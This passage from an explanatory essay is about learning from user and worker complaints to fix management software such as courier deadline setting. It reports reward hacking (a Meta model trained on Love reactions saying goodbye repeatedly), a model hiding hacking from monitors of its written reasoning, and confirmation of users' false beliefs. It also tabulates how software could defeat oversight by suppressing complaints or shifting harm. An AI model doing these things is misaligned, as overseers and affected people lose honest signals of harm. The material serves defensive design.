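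Meta has since run a trial with real users. People using the chat app for its AI assistant can mark an answer with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a scoring model to predict these reactions and added its score to the reward for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions, each on at least a million prompts.

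| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a Love reaction as they end a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and in reply to gibberish. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues report no targeting of vulnerable people, but they looked for changes mainly by using a sentiment classifier and reading examples, and they admit that this lacks the coverage to detect finer changes.

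*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper from Meta, concludes that models of users' reactions are unsuitable as a direct reward. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so their ratings favoured long answers over questions. At Cursor, a different quirk in the scoring had led to too many questions. The share of positive ratings also varied with the type of conversation, so the scoring model could base its scores on the type instead of the quality of the answer. A model that predicts couriers' complaints could similarly learn which couriers complain instead of which deadlines are too short.

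People also have to realise that something has gone wrong before they can complain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In separate data from users who had rated answers, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Claude had also confirmed some users' false beliefs, and most of those who appeared to act on them expressed no regret. The study shows that users can approve of answers that may harm them, though it didn't test whether training on ratings causes the problem.

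A model can also hide hacking, or cheating on its task, by not mentioning it in its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run in which pressure on the model's written reasoning cut its mentions of hacking by 61 per cent, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

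### From a trigger to a reward

An operator can learn from reports without using them as a reward. The table lists ways to use reports, ordered from least to most influence over the software.

| Use of reports | What it gains | How workers could game it | How the operator could game it | How the model could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for an investigation | Finds faults that nobody thought to test for | Send many reports about a favourite grievance | Investigate slowly, or not at all | Discourage reports, if it handles them |
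| Test for a new version | Stops a bad version before release | Exaggerate the past complaints used to build the test | Keep trying versions until one passes | Learn to pass the test, if training uses the same score |
| Condition for rollback | Limits how long a bad version runs | Complain together about a fair change they dislike | Set the threshold too high | Cause harm that appears only after the trial ends |
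| Corrected labels from upheld appeals | Gives the right answer in particular cases | Appeal with false evidence | Refuse appeals that would be costly to learn from | Make more errors where few people appeal |
| Constraint | Stops the software from trading harm for profit | Exaggerate harm to tighten the limit | Choose a lenient limit | Move harm to people or places the measure misses |
| Reward | Pushes the software to keep improving | Exaggerate every report | Choose a signal that rises with profit | Suppress complaints or win approval by other means |

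Reports work best as a trigger if the operator says in advance which pattern will lead to which action. Dai and colleagues give two hypothetical examples: a non-profit that collects complaints about a bank's lending software as evidence for a discrimination case, and an OpenAI reporting system that would lead the company to restore an earlier version of ChatGPT.

For a release test, the operator could train a model to predict complaints and run it on the deadlines that a new version proposes. Han and colleagues checked their Love score against ten earlier model versions that Meta hadn't trained directly to win Love reactions. Across these versions, the average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the reactions from real users. They recommend using the score only alongside tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mostly captures a positive tone. The score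 was also more trustworthy before Meta trained on it, because a model can learn in training to raise it by saying goodbye.

Even a score that stays out of training can mislead if the operator uses it to test too many versions. Suppose a bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If developers try 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The operator should therefore record every attempt and run a fresh test on any version that passes.

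A rollback condition helps when the tests miss something, as they did before OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update. But the harm has to appear while the operator can still tell which version caused it. Managers at delivery platforms said problems could take a week or two to show up. A company that released a version every five hours could go through 67 versions in two weeks, so a platform that wants to learn from couriers' complaints has to keep each version running for longer. It should also treat a rollback as temporary until somebody has checked the complaints, because couriers might object en masse to a fair change, such as having to scan a code at the customer's door.

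Upheld appeals correct the training data, but only for people who appealed. Suppose a platform trains a fraud detector on 1,000 past deactivations, 500 of drivers who are fluent in the app's language and 500 of drivers who are not. Fifty deactivations in each group were wrong. If 40 per cent of the wrongly deactivated fluent drivers appeal, 10 per cent of the others do, and all these appeals succeed, the corrected data will show 20 mistakes among fluent drivers and 5 among the rest. The apparent error rates will be 4 and 1 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent in both groups. A detector trained on these data would be too confident when it flagged less fluent drivers for fraud.

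Counting each successful appeal from a fluent driver 2.5 times and each one from other drivers ten times would restore the balance. But the platform can't know these weights without reinvestigating a random sample of deactivations. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* also mentions positive-unlabelled learning, a family of methods that treats cases without a report as unknown rather than fine. No weighting would help the courier whose appeal about a slow lift failed because the delivery really was late. Training the software on that refusal as a correct label would reinforce the bad rule.

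With a constraint, the software minimises the operator's cost C(x) over plans x whose burden on workers, B(x), stays within a limit L:

minimise C(x), subject to B(x) ≤ L

In the weighted sum C(x) + w · B(x), a large enough saving can outweigh any burden. A constraint on burden prevents this. For Meta's goodbyes, Han and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding predicted Love reactions only when the answer also scores high on helpfulness, but they left this to future work.

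The limit has to apply separately to relevant groups, such as tower-block deliveries. If tower blocks account for 20 per cent of deliveries, an overall limit of 5 per cent on impossible deadlines would allow 25 per cent of tower-block deadlines to be impossible, as long as all the others were fair. The operator also has to measure B from independently timed deliveries, because if it counts complaints instead, the software can meet the limit by stopping couriers from complaining.

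An operator can reward the software for a lower rate of harm in a random sample of deliveries, and use complaints only to find kinds of harm the operator hasn't been measuring. The reward then doesn't depend on how often workers report harm. This makes training slower, because timing a few hundred deliveries takes far longer than counting clicks. The sampled deliveries also have to look like all the others to the software, or it may learn to reduce harm only in those.

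### Reading the objective as evidence

If reports show that a rule causes harm, the operator still has to work out what the rule should have been. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for this, in which software treats the objective its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted, taking into account the situations in which the designer expected to use it.

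Let w be a possible true objective and s the stated one. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | s) ∝ P(s | w) · P(w)

where P(w) is how plausible w seemed beforehand and the symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(s | w) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is how good the behaviour produced by s would be in those situations, as measured by w, and β is the designer's reliability. When β is zero, the designer chooses at random, and a larger β makes a poor choice less likely.

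Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where a robot had to reach a target and prefer dirt to grass. The designer's maps contained no lava, so the stated objective didn't properly account for it. On new maps with 5 per cent lava, a robot that followed the objective literally often drove into it. The new method treated objectives with and without a lava penalty as plausible, because both would have worked equally well on the original maps. When the method was combined with a planner that prepares for the worst plausible objective, the robot mostly avoided the lava.

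The missing allowance for tower blocks is a similar omission. Suppose the operator wants deadlines that an honest courier can only just meet. Of two candidate rules, one allows time for distance alone and the other adds six minutes in tower blocks. Both seem equally plausible at first. The designer wrote the distance-only rule.

If the designer tested the rule only on houses, both candidates give the same deadlines there, so the designer's choice says nothing about lifts. The chance that the rule should include them stays at 50 per cent. If the designer also tested it on tower blocks, leaving out the lift would have been a visible mistake. Suppose β times the difference in value is 2.2. A designer who needed to include lifts would then leave them out only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a designer who didn't. The chance that the rule should include lifts falls to

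(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 10%

Workers' reports can then update both figures. The complaint rates used earlier, 30 per cent where the deadline is too short and 5 per cent where it is fair, give a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose somebody independent then times the lift, and a long wait is 19 times as likely when the deadline needs the extra time as when it does not.

| Evidence | Chance that the rule should include lifts, if the designer tested only houses | Chance, if the designer also tested tower blocks |
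|---|---|---|
| The stated rule | 50% | 10% |
| The rule and no complaint | 42% | 8% |
| The rule and a complaint | 86% | 40% |
| The rule, a complaint and a long timed wait | 99% | 93% |

A single worker's complaint about a rule is most informative under conditions in which the developers never tested the rule. An operator that records which buildings, shifts and kinds of weather the developers considered will know which complaints to take most seriously. If the software suppresses a complaint, the operator can't learn from it and will mistake its absence for weak evidence that the rule is sound.

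Hadfield-Menell and colleagues updated only on the stated objective and suggested asking the designer further questions. Adding workers' reports extends their idea, but it has a serious limit. Suppose there is a third candidate, in which the operator knows about the lifts and wants couriers to make up the time. Couriers would complain just as often as they would under the candidate that adds six minutes, so their complaints can't distinguish a mistake from a conflict of interest, and the operator has to say which it is.

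The method also works only if the right rule is among its candidates. If nobody has thought to include a rule that accounts for lifts, it can only select among wrong ones. A courier who writes "I had to wait for the lift" supplies the missing rule, which may be more valuable than any update to the probabilities.

The original method considered only objectives that are weighted sums of features, and assumed that designers make random errors rather than sharing a blind spot. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, allows the true objective to take any form for which Bayesian calculation is feasible. Cautious planning can also be wasteful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and a cautious delivery platform might allow extra time at every new type of building, including those where a porter takes the meal at the door.

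### From a report to a changed deadline

A complete procedure would keep the complaint count out of the software's reward but still let complaints change its objective. Developers and regulators have tried most of the steps separately, but the full sequence is only a proposal.

| Step | What has been tried |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect and pool reports | Vaccine regulators do this, but Dai and colleagues know of no public mechanism in mainstream use for AI |
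| 2. Verify the pattern in a random sample | Researchers have surveyed workers about violations they never reported; timing couriers' deliveries for this purpose is a proposal |
| 3. Decide whether the fault is a case error, a bad objective or a conflict of interest | Proposed |
| 4. Change the objective | Meituan did this for red lights, after years of pressure |
| 5. Test the new version before release | Cursor does this, and Meta checked its Love score against past releases |
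| 6. Release it to a random group, with a rollback condition | Meta and Cursor have run randomised trials, and OpenAI has withdrawn an update |
| 7. Check people who did not complain | Proposed for software that manages people |

In the tower-block example, an administrator outside the platform collects couriers' reports, along with the building type and the software version that set each deadline. The managing system has no access to the reporting form and doesn't answer the reports. A statistical test of the pooled reports shows that tower blocks appear in them more often than their share of deliveries would predict.

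Someone independent then times a random sample of tower-block deliveries, whether or not anyone complained. Suppose 10 per cent have deadlines that no honest courier could meet, and couriers have been making 3 complaints per 100 deliveries. If all the complaints are true, couriers are reporting about 30 per cent of these deadlines.

The investigator gives the operator the timings and asks whether it wants the deadline to allow for lifts. If the operator says no, the matter goes to a union or a regulator, and retraining won't settle it. If it says yes, it adds a term for the time between the street door and the customer's door.

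The operator shouldn't estimate the added delivery time from couriers' taps. Some couriers tap "delivered" in the lobby, before reaching the customer's door, so a model trained on those records would add 3.6 minutes when couriers need six. The operator can instead use the investigator's timings or scans made at the customer's door.

Before release, the operator runs the new rule on last month's deliveries to see whether it makes deadlines worse anywhere else. It then applies the rule to half of the tower blocks, chosen at random, and keeps the old rule in the others for a fixed period. It also says in advance what would make it withdraw the change, such as a rise in failed deliveries or in accidents. If complaints fall in the buildings with the old rule too, something other than the new rule is probably reducing them.

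Suppose complaints fall from 3 to 1 per 100 deliveries in the buildings with the new rule. The investigator then times 400 deliveries there that nobody complained about. If the rule worked and couriers still report 30 per cent of impossible deadlines, about 9 of the 400 will have had an impossible deadline. If the harm is unchanged and only the reporting rate has fallen, about 36 will have had one. Chance is unlikely to hide a difference that large. The investigator needs to survey couriers who have left the platform since the change separately.

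The platform can run a cheaper version of this check every month. Where door scans show that a deadline was impossible, it can calculate what share of the affected couriers complained. If that share drops from 30 to 10 per cent, complaints have become a worse guide to harm, and the operator should find out why before training on complaints again.
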